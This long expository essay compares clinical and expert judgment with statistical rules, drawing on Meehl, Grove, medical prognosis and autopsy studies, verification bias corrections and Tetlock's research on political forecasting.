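$$\text{corr}(x_1 + x_2,\; 2x_1 + x_2) = \frac{2 + 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.95$$

The equal-weight sum keeps 95% of the ideal formula's correlation with the outcome, so a correlation of 0.50 falls only to 0.47. If the two facts tend to go together, as test scores and school grades do, the loss is even smaller. Getting a direction wrong is much worse. Subtracting the second fact when it should be added keeps only 32% of the correlation, so 0.50 falls to 0.16.

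Experts still have important work to do, because someone has to know which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought people were good at this but bad at combining the facts. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system. The doctors recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived, but a formula using the recorded features did predict survival.

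In the 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a scale also predicted outcomes better than the psychiatric staff did. The scale added up 30 items, many of them psychiatrists' impressions of a patient's character, with weights based on earlier research. Grove and Meehl's figures for 343 patients imply that the scale put about 81% in the correct one of five outcome categories, while the staff put about 45% in the correct one. The staff's forecasts were less accurate even though they had probably influenced the later ratings of improvement.

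Across their 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas did best and that adding up raw scores with equal weights did less well. This may be partly because the scores were raw, since a test marked out of 800 will outweigh a grade average marked out of 4 unless someone first puts them on a common scale.

A formula can also beat the judges and still predict poorly. A dean told Dawes that a formula with a correlation of 0.4 was not much better than an admissions committee with 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation in student success (0.4 squared) is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the rest was predictable. He had a point, but the comparison with the committee rested on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale.

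### What the large reviews found

By the 1990s there were enough studies to count systematically. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on matters from medical diagnosis to business failure. They took the median difference in each study and counted it as a clear win only if it was fairly large, such as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, the rule won in 64 studies, the professional won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied. In the full analysis, which Grove published with four colleagues in 2000, rules were about 10% more accurate on average and clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis.

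Training and experience made little difference to how professionals fared against the rules. The eight studies that professionals won had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl suspected a mixture of luck and extra information. They called the literature "almost 100% consistent", which is fair if a tie counts for the rule. They argued that it should, because rules usually cost less. But in just over half of the studies the rule was not clearly more accurate, which matters to someone deciding whether to replace a professional.

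Ægisdóttir and colleagues' 2006 review focused on mental health professionals and reached a similar result. In its most rigorous set of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the professionals. Recht reports that statistics did better in 52% of the comparisons, the two were about equal in 38%, and the professionals did better in 10%.

For hiring and university admissions, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The average correlations were:

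| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Formulas nearly always predict better for the people they were fitted to than for new applicants, so Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this. Under their strictest correction, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. Eight of the 25 samples used equal weights, which can't be overfitted because they aren't fitted to data, and the formula still did better than the experts in all eight. In one of these samples, of 270 people, the equal-weight average correlated 0.31 with job performance, while the experts' overall judgment of the same material correlated 0.20.

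### Medicine looks different

A newer review found almost no gap. In *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered 41 studies that compared clinicians with statistical models at predicting what would happen to patients. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. The review's 124 direct comparisons split very differently from the older tallies:

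| Review | Rule better | No clear difference | Professional better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and Meehl, 136 studies | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 48 comparisons | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues, 124 comparisons | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The rows use different standards. Grove and Meehl went by the size of the difference, while Colunga-Lozano and colleagues went by statistical significance, so a real difference in a small study could fail to reach significance and be counted in the middle column. Their 124 comparisons came from only 29 studies, so a few studies with many comparisons could have shaped the totals. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the 41 studies as having a high risk of bias. Still, it would take a great deal of bias to turn a ratio of 64 to 8 into one of 31 to 35.

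Models were better calibrated than professionals in all four studies that compared calibration, which fits Boeck and colleagues' finding that intensive-care staff were too pessimistic. AUC does not measure this fault. Hit rates can reflect it, because a doctor who is too pessimistic about every patient will wrongly predict death for some who were likely to live. Some of the contrast with the older reviews may therefore come from the choice of score.

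The results are similar in diagnosis. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 46 comparisons between doctors and rules for conditions such as blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. They included only rules that had been tested on patients from a different time, place or setting than the patients used to build them. In 36 comparisons, patients cleared by the rule were about as likely to have the disease as patients cleared by doctors. In nine of the 36, the rule also cleared more people, which could spare them further tests. No rule had both a smaller share of missed diagnoses and more people cleared than the doctors did.

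Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences between doctors and rules come from how much risk each accepts before clearing a patient. One of their studies followed 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lung. The doctors identified 71% of the clots and correctly cleared 69% of the patients without one. A checklist called PERC identified 96% of the clots but correctly cleared only 25% of the patients without one. The checklist is the safer choice if a missed clot is far worse than an unnecessary scan, but these figures don't show that it is better than the doctors at distinguishing patients with clots from those without.

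Other medical evidence is mixed. JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* summarises a review of emergency medicine in which decision aids beat doctors in 2 of 21 studies. For stroke, *Comparison of Statistical and Clinical Predictions of Functional Outcome after Ischemic Stroke* concluded that models predicted poor recovery at least as well as doctors' informal forecasts.

### Did the doctors simply know more?

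A doctor at the bedside can see how a patient breathes, hear what the family says and notice that the patient looks worse than yesterday, while a model may have only age, blood pressure and a few test results. If the two predict equally well, the doctor could be using information less effectively than the model but making up for it by having more.

In 33 of Sanders and colleagues' 46 comparisons, doctors had to collect data in a structured way before giving their own opinion, and the data often included the items in the rule. They could then consider all the rule's facts as well as the patient in front of them. Collecting the data may even have improved their judgment by making them look for facts they might otherwise have missed.

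Sometimes the professional and the model each have information that the other lacks. In *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models*, a study from Iran, the doctors had examined the patients and knew their histories, while the best-performing model used laboratory results that the doctors had not yet seen. Grove and Meehl would have excluded this comparison because neither side had all of the other's information. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues set a looser condition, requiring only a direct statistical comparison between model and clinician.

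Extra information can't explain the whole contrast, though. In most of Grove and Meehl's studies, the professional also had more information than the rule and still seldom predicted better. Sarbin's counsellors had an interview and a folder of tests, which didn't improve their predictions. Schuessler describes a researcher who, in 1934, asked several prisoners to guess how 150 inmates they knew personally would do on parole. For the 110 inmates whose outcomes were known by 1950, the prisoners' guesses did slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither did much better than the base rate.

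The kind of extra information probably matters more than the amount. A patient's breathing is closely tied to whether the patient survives the week, whereas a student's hobbies may have little to do with first-term grades. Some of the medical studies also gave the rules a harder test. The models in the Iranian study came from Western hospitals, and its researchers suggest that differences in patients and treatment may have hurt the models' performance. Sarbin's equation, by contrast, was based on data from earlier students at the same university.

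The medical results address whether a hospital would predict better by relying on a typical existing model than on its doctors. On the results so far, it usually wouldn't gain much for ranking patients. This question is more practical than Meehl's, which was about combining the same facts, so the results don't overturn his answer. A study could separate the two questions by having the doctors record what they noticed, giving those notes to the model, and scoring both again.

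### Do rules win by definition?

Recht argues that Meehl's result should not be surprising, because the way researchers score predictions almost guarantees it. He starts with a group of people, each of whom either has the outcome (*y* = 1) or doesn't (*y* = 0). Someone records a set of facts *x* about each person, and each forecaster's result is the average of a scoring formula *S* over everyone in the group.

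Next, sort the people into groups with identical recorded facts. Since a prediction may depend only on those facts, everyone in a group must get the same prediction, *p*<sub>x</sub>. Write *w*<sub>x</sub> for the group's share of all the people in the study, and *q*<sub>x</sub> for the share of the group who have the outcome. The average score becomes

$$\text{Average score} = \sum_x w_x\left[(1 - q_x)\,S(p_x, 0) + q_x\,S(p_x, 1)\right]$$

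The best prediction for each individual in a group depends only on the group's outcome rate and the scoring formula. Under the Brier score, it is the outcome rate itself. Under plain accuracy, it is whichever outcome is more common in the group. If a missed case is penalized nine times as heavily as a false alarm, it is best to predict the outcome whenever the rate is above 10%. In each case, a table of past frequencies is the natural way to estimate the best prediction. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that choosing the measure in effect determines the best method.

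Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them die. Forecasting a 30% risk of death for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.21. A doctor who thinks some patients look worse than others forecasts 50% for half of them and 10% for the other half. If those impressions are unrelated to who dies, the doctor gets a worse score, 0.25, because varying the forecasts only added noise.

But suppose the doctor notices something that nobody recorded and gives 20 of the patients an 80% risk, and 16 of them die. The doctor gives the other 80 a 17.5% risk, and 14 of them die. The doctor's score is then about 0.15, much better than the table's. Recht's argument doesn't cover this doctor, because it applies only when everyone with the same record gets the same prediction. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema almost every Friday but has just broken his leg. If someone records the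 broken leg, the table can use it too, and Recht's argument applies again. So whether professionals beat the table in practice depends a lot on whether anyone records such facts.

The argument also concerns the best possible rule, which needs outcome rates that nobody knows when making the prediction. A real rule uses estimates from past cases. Under the Brier score, the penalty for missing the true rate is the square of the error. Suppose the true rate for the group of 100 patients is 30%. An old table that gives 50% has a penalty of 0.04, while a doctor who says 35% for all of them has a penalty of only 0.0025. The doctor scores better without knowing anything that isn't in the record. Only a test can show whether an existing rule is closer to the true rates than a professional. Recht accepts this, and lists ways a rule can go wrong, such as using too few facts, too many facts or useless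 ones, or missing data.

Parole violation rates can change quickly, leaving prediction tables out of date. Illinois researchers extended Burgess's work to 9,000 cases and produced a new table in 1938. When another researcher checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates were lower than predicted at every level of risk, by about 13% on average. A larger check, on 8,013 parolees, confirmed that the table was out of date. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin then found a way to update it each year, using the men's first year on parole to estimate how many would violate over the full five years. This made the predicted rates reasonably accurate, but it didn't guarantee that the table would make fewer mistakes than predicting from the base rate alone. Across 22 published parole tables, the average reduction in mistakes was only 16%.

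In Illinois the rates had shifted, which is a failure of calibration. A table can also fail to rank people correctly by risk. In a study of federal prisoners, researchers built a table from 5,683 men released in one year and tested it on 2,838 released in the following six months. Violation rates changed steadily with the score in the first group but erratically in the second.

Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about change. They argue that the qualities that make someone good at a job have been stable for decades, and that a weighted sum still works when the ideal weights change, unless one of the facts it uses starts to predict the opposite outcome. The arithmetic of equal weights supports them on ranking, but the predicted rates can still become wrong. Change can mislead professionals too, since their experience also comes from the past. Recht notes that if new cases are completely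 unlike old ones, neither professionals nor rules can predict them well. His practical complaint is about maintenance, since medical risk scores may stay the same for decades while technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems.

Rules need recorded facts, but this restricts them less than it did in Meehl's time. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed electronic health records, so a rule can use notes that once only a person could read. Someone still has to write the notes, and the outcome still has to be one of a few options that a researcher can check. Recht also worries that the average score leaves out benefits to the individual that a family doctor or a judge may weigh but no recorded outcome captures. Professionals who rely on rules too often may also lose some of their skill.

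A better average score may not change any decision. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises clinical researchers for treating prediction as an end in itself, when its purpose is to help choose a treatment. In the paper's simplest case, one treatment is better when the probability of illness is above some threshold, and another is better below it. If the threshold is 10% and a patient's true risk is 30%, a doctor's estimate of 50% and a model's estimate of 30% lead to the same treatment, even though the model's estimate has the better expected Brier score. An estimate of 8% would lead to the wrong treatment, although it is only slightly further from the true risk than the doctor's.

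## How often do later findings confirm a doctor's diagnosis or prognosis?

Checking a prognosis is fairly simple, because after 28 days, for example, a patient is either alive or dead. A diagnosis is harder to check, because someone has to find out what disease the patient really had, and whether anyone looks often depends on the doctor's own opinion. Researchers check a diagnosis against a reference standard, which is the test, follow-up or autopsy they accept as showing whether it was right.

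### What each kind of check can settle

A biopsy or an operation lets a pathologist examine the suspect tissue directly, but the surgeon has to know where to cut. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans that look for spread in patients with cancer of the oesophagus. Doctors can biopsy any bright spot on the scan, but if there are no bright spots, they don't know where to take a sample. A biopsy can therefore show that a suspicion was wrong, but it can seldom show whether an all-clear was right. Other checks are too dangerous to use on everyone. Angiography, in which dye is injected into the blood vessels, can show a clot in the lung, but doctors consider it unethical for patients who probably don't have one.

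Follow-up means waiting to see whether signs of the disease appear. It works for patients whom nobody would operate on, but it may define the disease differently than tissue examination does. If a mildly inflamed appendix heals without treatment, follow-up counts the patient as not having had appendicitis, even though the inflammation would have been visible under a microscope. As de Groot and colleagues point out, a doctor deciding whether to operate may care less about inflamed cells than about whether the patient will recover without surgery. Follow-up is therefore arguably the better standard here, although no one could ethically withhold surgery from every patient to use it.

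Researchers often check diagnoses one way for some patients and another way for the rest, then pool the results. In a study of a quick test for broken elbows, patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while those who passed were meant to get only a telephone call 7 to 10 days later. But 181 of those who passed had an X-ray anyway, so de Groot and colleagues could estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone. By that estimate, the share of passing patients who had no fracture was lower than the study had reported, and below the 97% that doctors wanted. The telephone calls had probably missed some fractures, though a fracture that causes no trouble after ten days may not matter much.

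An autopsy can reveal diseases that nobody suspected, but it provides no information about patients who survived. Pathologists' mistakes can also count against the doctor. Saracci (1991), in *Is necropsy a valid monitor of clinical diagnosis performance?*, imagines 2,000 deaths, 200 of them from lung cancer. The doctors recognised 180 of the cancers, so their sensitivity was 90%. If pathologists wrongly find lung cancer in 2% of the other 1,800 bodies, they add 36 false cancers, and the doctors had diagnosed lung cancer in only two of those patients. The doctors then appear to have caught 182 of 236 cancers, or 77%. Saracci's rule of thumb is that the pathologists' errors should be 10 to 100 times rarer than the disease.

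### What autopsies find

*The value of the autopsy in three medical eras* (Goldman, Sayson and colleagues, 1983) examined 100 randomly chosen autopsies from each of the academic years 1960, 1970 and 1980 at one university hospital. In all three years, about 10% of the autopsies revealed a major disease that the doctors had missed and whose diagnosis might have led them to change the treatment and prolong the patient's life. Another 12% revealed a missed major disease whose diagnosis would not have changed the treatment. Later researchers adopted this distinction and call the two kinds of missed diagnosis class I and class II.

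Figures from later work are similar or somewhat lower. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?*, a study of 1,800 autopsies in Berlin, cites a 2003 review of 53 sets of autopsies, in which the share with a major missed diagnosis ranged from 4.1% to 49.8%. *Clinical vs. autopsy diagnostic discrepancies in the intensive care unit* (Marcoen, Blot and colleagues, 2024) combined 42 studies covering 6,305 autopsies. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* covers three years in one hospital's intensive care unit, where pathologists examined 53% of the patients who died.

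| Autopsies | Any major missed diagnosis | Might have changed the outcome (class I) |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman and colleagues, 300 autopsies | about 22% | about 10% |
| 2003 review, median of 53 sets | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| Marcoen and colleagues, 42 intensive-care studies | 19.3% | 6.5% |
| *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis*, one intensive care unit | 10.1% | 2.3% |

Doctors can miss a diagnosis without making a mistake. In *Are autopsy findings still relevant to the management of critically ill patients*, by Fröhlich, Ryan and colleagues (2014), reviewers who did not know the autopsy results examined the medical records of intensive-care patients. The doctors' findings and the autopsies differed in 21% of cases, but only 2.4% had a difference that might have affected the outcome. Fröhlich and colleagues judged that in more than half of the cases that differed, the doctors could not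 have made the diagnosis in the time they had, even with appropriate tests.

The figures in the right-hand column of the table are also less reliable than they look. An autopsy can show that a patient had a clot in the lung, but not that treating it would have saved the patient. Reviewers have to judge that, and their judgments vary widely. In the single intensive care unit, reviewers put about 23% of the major missed diagnoses in class I (2.3 out of 10.1). In a small South African study, *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, the figure was 88%. The hospitals and patients differed, and the reviewers may also have had different ideas of what earlier treatment could have achieved.

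The confirmation rate is the share of a doctor's diagnoses that the autopsy confirms. Unlike the figures above, it estimates the chance that a given diagnosis is right, so a patient who has just received a diagnosis may well want it. But it can't show whether doctors in one hospital or decade are better than those in another, because it also depends on how common the disease is. Saracci illustrates this with an invented comparison of 300 deaths in 1955 and 300 in 1985. In both years doctors recognise 90% of cancers and correctly rule out cancer in 95% of the other patients. But cancer causes 30 of the deaths in 1955 and 90 in 1985, so the confirmation rate for cancer rises from 66% (27 of 41 diagnoses) to 89% (81 of 91), although the doctors have not improved.

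### Which patients get an autopsy

US hospitals once autopsied 40% to 60% of the patients who died there and now autopsy less than 5%, according to *The autopsy is not dead*. If doctors mostly request autopsies for puzzling cases, the missed diagnoses in the table would exaggerate how often doctors are wrong.

Shojania, Burton and colleagues (2005), in *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, accept that this happens but think that the effect is modest. They compare three intensive care units:

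| Unit | Deaths followed by autopsy | Autopsies with an important missed diagnosis | Missed diagnoses found per 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 8% | 39% | 3 |
| French | 53% | 32% | 17 |
| Belgian | 93% | 26% | 24 |

Autopsies revealed missed diagnoses less often where pathologists autopsied a larger share of the patients who died, as one would expect if doctors choose doubtful cases for autopsy. But even in the Belgian unit, which autopsied nearly every patient who died, 26% of autopsies revealed a missed diagnosis.

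The last column, the product of the other two, bears on a dispute about autopsy policy. Marcoen and colleagues also found that missed diagnoses were less common in units with more autopsies. They conclude that doing more autopsies doesn't reveal more major errors, and they favour letting doctors choose the cases. But they measured the share of autopsies that reveal an error, and that share can fall while the number of errors found rises. The comparison here is rough because the three units differ in many ways, but examining 93 patients instead of 8 would probably uncover more errors.

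Selection also makes it hard to know whether diagnosis has improved. By Saracci's figures, the share of autopsies in Goldman and colleagues' hospital that revealed a treatable missed disease was 8% in 1960, 12% in 1970 and 11% in 1980, which suggests no progress. But the share of deaths followed by an autopsy fell from 75% to 38% over the same period. If doctors had missed no treatable disease in the patients who weren't autopsied, the error rates for all deaths would be 6%, 8.5% and 4.2%, which would suggest an improvement by 1980. If they had missed treatable disease just as often in those patients, the rates for all deaths would match the autopsy rates. The autopsy data alone can't show which is closer to the truth. In later studies, the Berlin researchers found that major missed diagnoses became less common, while Marcoen and colleagues found no change over time in the class I rate in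 intensive care.

### Do doctors know when they are likely to be wrong?

Cameron and McGoogan (1981) compared doctors' confidence in their main diagnosis with autopsy findings and found that confidence was fairly closely related to accuracy. Even so, about a quarter of the diagnoses that doctors called "fairly certain" were wrong, so a hospital that autopsied only the uncertain cases would miss such errors. Diagnoses were no more accurate for patients who had spent longer in hospital. For strokes and infections, they were wrong more often than right.

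We can't tell whether these doctors were overconfident, because we don't know what probability they meant by "fairly certain". A doctor who meant about 75% was perfectly calibrated, while one who meant 95% was badly overconfident. The study would have been much more informative if the doctors had written down a number.

Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, found no useful relation between confidence and error. They reviewed the records of an intensive care unit where 270 patients had died in two years and pathologists had autopsied 126. They sorted the doctors' diagnoses into three levels of certainty and looked for missed diseases that doctors could probably have treated. They found these in 8.7% of patients with completely certain diagnoses, 10.0% of those with minor uncertainty and 10.5% of those with major uncertainty.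 With only 12 such errors, one or two patients could have changed the pattern, and a moderate link remains possible.

The two studies also measured different things. Cameron and McGoogan counted how often the main diagnosis was wrong. Podbregar and colleagues counted new diseases that the doctors had not found, and a doctor can be rightly certain that a patient has pneumonia while missing a clot in the lung. I suspect this explains much of the difference in their results, because a doctor's confidence in one diagnosis need not reflect the chance that another disease was missed. Shojania and colleagues cite several other studies in which doctors had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would reveal something important.

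### Verification bias

When researchers check some kinds of cases more often than others, the doctor's apparent accuracy can be badly wrong even if every individual check is perfect. This is verification bias. Another of Saracci's invented examples shows how it works. Of 300 patients who died, 90 had cancer, and doctors had diagnosed 81 of those cancers. Pathologists examine everyone whom the doctors had diagnosed with cancer, but only one in three of the others:

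| Doctor's diagnosis | All deaths: cancer | All deaths: no cancer | Examined: cancer | Examined: no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 81 | 10 | 81 | 10 |
| Something else | 9 | 200 | 3 | 67 |
| Total | 90 | 210 | 84 | 77 |

The true sensitivity is 81/90 = 90%. A researcher who counts only the examined patients gets 81/84 = 96%, because six of the nine missed cancers were in patients nobody examined. The same researcher underestimates specificity, getting 67/77 = 87% instead of the true 200/210 = 95%, because the count leaves out most of the patients the doctors correctly cleared.

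Some of the figures survive. Among patients diagnosed with cancer, 89% had it, and among those diagnosed with something else, 4.3% had it, whether one counts everybody or only the examined (9 of 209, or 3 of 70). The standard correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised, relies on this. It takes the rate of disease among the examined patients in each row and applies it to everyone in that row:

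$$\text{Corrected sensitivity} = \frac{N_+ r_+}{N_+ r_+ + N_- r_-}$$

Here *N*<sub>+</sub> and *N*<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of patients whom the doctors did and did not diagnose with the disease, and *r*<sub>+</sub> and *r*<sub>−</sub> are the shares of examined patients in each group who turned out to have it. In the example,

$$\frac{91 \times \frac{81}{91}}{91 \times \frac{81}{91} + 209 \times \frac{3}{70}} = \frac{81}{81 + 9} = 90\%$$

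The correction works only if the examined patients in each row are typical of that row. Suppose doctors had doubts about some patients in the second row and sent those for autopsy, so that the 70 examined patients included six of the nine missed cancers instead of three. The formula would then estimate 18 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 82%, which is too low. If researchers know what made the doctors suspicious, they can reduce this error by estimating the missing results from similar patients. But as de Groot and colleagues note, researchers can't tell from the data whether the choice also depended on something nobody recorded.

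Chance is another problem, because the corrected figure can depend on very few patients. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a made-up screening programme in which 100 of 500 people have an abnormal scan. Biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers. The other 400 people have a normal scan, and biopsies of 40 of them find five cancers. The apparent sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%. The Begg-Greenes formula estimates 67 cancers among all the people with abnormal scans and 50 among all those with normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%. Each cancer found after a normal scan counts as ten in this estimate, so finding three instead of five would raise the corrected figure to 69%, and finding seven would lower it to 49%.

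It is better to plan the checks in advance. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* describes a study that could not follow up all 290 of its injured children. The researchers planned to follow all 85 whom a screening test had marked as at risk, and the first 92 of the 205 it had marked as low risk. They chose the low-risk children by the order in which they joined, not by anyone's suspicions, so the correction's assumption was reasonable. Saracci recommends the same approach for autopsies, and prefers a moderate random sample of deaths to a large biased one.

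Shojania and colleagues had to correct studies that had no such sample. One hospital diagnosed 77 living patients with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and found six more cases at autopsy. That gives a sensitivity of 77/83 = 93%. But the hospital performed autopsies after only 14% of deaths. If dissections were just as common in the unexamined patients, there would have been about 43 missed cases (6/0.14) and the sensitivity would be 64%. That figure is probably too low, because doctors do send some of the more doubtful cases for autopsy. Shojania and colleagues estimated from their earlier review of 40 years of autopsy studies that a hospital of this kind would find a major error in 26% of autopsies if it examined 14% of deaths, but in only 10% if it examined them all. They therefore multiplied the 43 cases by 10/26 to get about 16 missed dissections and a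 sensitivity of 82%.

The same method lowered the estimated sensitivity for active tuberculosis from 96% to 83%, with a plausible range of 42% to 91%. The range is wide because nobody knew the hospitals' autopsy rate, and when that rate is very low, a small change in the assumed figure changes the estimate a lot. The correction also assumes that a pattern found for major errors in general holds for each disease. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, but the direction of the correction is hard to dispute, because ignoring missed cases among deaths without an autopsy can only overstate how often doctors catch the disease.

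### Survival estimates by doctors and nurses

Verification bias matters less in prognosis, because researchers can usually find out whether every patient lived. In Boeck and colleagues' study of ventilated patients, the survival estimates had an AUC (often called the c-statistic in medical research) of 0.78 for the junior doctors, 0.75 for the attending physicians and 0.74 for the nurses. The models that combined all the recorded measurements scored between 0.67 and 0.72. These results are in line with the 2024 review, in which clinicians ranked patients about as well as models did.

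Seniority did not improve the ranking. The plausible ranges for junior doctors (0.74 to 0.81) and attending physicians (0.72 to 0.79) overlap too much to conclude that it made the ranking worse. The junior doctors did better than the nurses by more than chance would easily explain. Boeck and colleagues suggest that nurses often don't know all the details of a patient's examinations, although they know more about the patient's life.

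All three groups were 20 points too pessimistic about patients they thought were in danger. The error was similar in medical and surgical patients, in older and younger ones, and across hospitals, so it didn't come from a single team. It also didn't affect how they ranked patients, because lowering every low estimate by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. But a family may agree to stop treatment after hearing "10%" when they would have refused after hearing "30%".

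A standard illness score helped correct the staff's estimates. Boeck and colleagues grouped patients by the staff's estimates of their chance of survival, then divided each group by the score. Even among patients the staff thought likely to die, those with lower-risk scores survived more often than those with higher-risk scores. The researchers suggest treating a disagreement between the staff and the score as a sign that the prognosis is uncertain.

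The doctors in the study of emergency patients in Iran were worse at ranking patients by risk, and their probability estimates were poor. Five senior trainees estimated the risk of dying in hospital for 2,205 patients, straight after first examining them, and 19.3% of the patients died. The doctors' AUC was 0.68. Their Brier score was 0.15, barely better than the 0.156 they would have scored by giving every patient the base rate of 19.3%. It is less clear whether they overestimated or underestimated high risks. *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* reports that they overestimated risks of around 15% to 25% and underestimated those above 30%. But the researchers' formula for correcting the estimates turns a stated risk of 70% into about 46%, which would mean that the doctors overestimated high risks too.

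Doctors tend to make the opposite mistake with terminally ill patients. Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont reported in 2000 that doctors who referred patients to hospices overestimated how long the patients would live much more often than they underestimated it. Those doctors predicted a length of time, while the intensive-care staff estimated the chance of surviving to a fixed date. Even so, a hospital can't infer from doctors elsewhere whether its own are pessimistic or optimistic. Adding 20 points to every low estimate of survival would have helped in Boeck and colleagues' hospitals, but it would make an optimistic doctor's estimates less accurate. To find the right adjustment, a hospital has to record its own staff's estimates for the kind of patient in question and compare them with what happens.

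## How accurate are political experts' forecasts?

Political forecasts should be easier to check than diagnoses, since everyone can see whether a government has fallen. When they are hard to check, the cause is usually vague wording. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance. An expert who says that war might follow can therefore defend the forecast whatever happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking experts for numerical probabilities instead, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

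### Tetlock's study

The 284 experts included political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. They made about 29,000 predictions, such as whether states would hold together, how fast economies would grow and whether wars would break out.

Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the basic format. Each question had three possible answers. For example, a government might lose ground, keep its position or gain strength at the next election, or economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each answer from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. The answers covered every possibility and didn't overlap, so exactly one had to come true, and Tetlock could score the forecast once its date had passed.

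Tetlock scored the experts' forecasts for calibration and discrimination, and compared them with several benchmarks. The most famous is random guessing, or the "dart-throwing chimpanzee", which gives each of three possible answers an equal chance. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, and worse than random guessing.

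Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared Tetlock's experts with Canadian intelligence analysts in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. They report that the forecasts of even Tetlock's best forecasters explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes. Their figures imply that the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was about 17 percentage points. Much of that gap was overconfidence. Tetlock said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that events that experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

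Overconfidence can bring experts' scores close to the chimp's even when the experts know a good deal. Suppose an expert's favourite among the three answers is right 60% of the time, nearly twice as often as chance, but the expert always gives it 90% and the other two 5% each. Adding up the squared errors over all three answers gives an average penalty of 0.70. The chimp gives each answer an equal chance, so it is never overconfident and its penalty is always 0.67. If the expert had given the favourite 60% and the others 20% each, the average penalty would have been 0.56.

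In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, a post on the blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan raises another objection. He argues that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps guessing at random. Tetlock avoided "dumb questions", which experts would have got right far more often than chance, and he sorted the possible answers into sensible ranges. Without those ranges, a chimp asked for a growth rate might have said a million per cent. Caplan is right that the comparison with chance depends heavily on the questions. But the average expert also did worse than the extrapolation rules on the same questions, with the same ranges. Collins suggests, as a partial excuse, that people filling in a survey with nothing at stake probably answered many questions without much thought.

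*Value of Expertise For Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 novice forecasts of what the parties to eight real conflicts would decide. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing, though eight conflicts are too few to settle whether expertise improves such forecasts. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that experts know less than they think on some kinds of question and struggle to beat very simple benchmarks on others, but he rejects the idea that subject experts are useless.

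### Which experts did better?

Experience, qualifications, political ideology and access to classified information made no difference to accuracy. Experts also did no better on their own subject than on others. An expert on Russia who answers a question about Canada is an informed non-specialist, so this result suggests that specialising adds little once someone follows world affairs closely. Gardner and Tetlock put the point of diminishing returns at about the level of an attentive reader of a high-quality news outlet. The students' poor results suggest that knowing at least that much does help.

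In the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock describes a "perversely inverse relationship" between his best indicators of good judgment and the qualities the media prize in pundits, such as the tenacity to win ideological arguments.

Experts' style of thinking did predict their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing, apply it everywhere and are confident in the result. "Foxes" draw on many sources and accept that the evidence conflicts. Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the extrapolation rules, though not by much, while hedgehogs lost to both. LeCompte notes in a review of Tetlock's book, also called *Expert Political Judgment*, that hedgehogs predicted too much change. That would put them at a particular disadvantage against a rule that always predicts more of the same.

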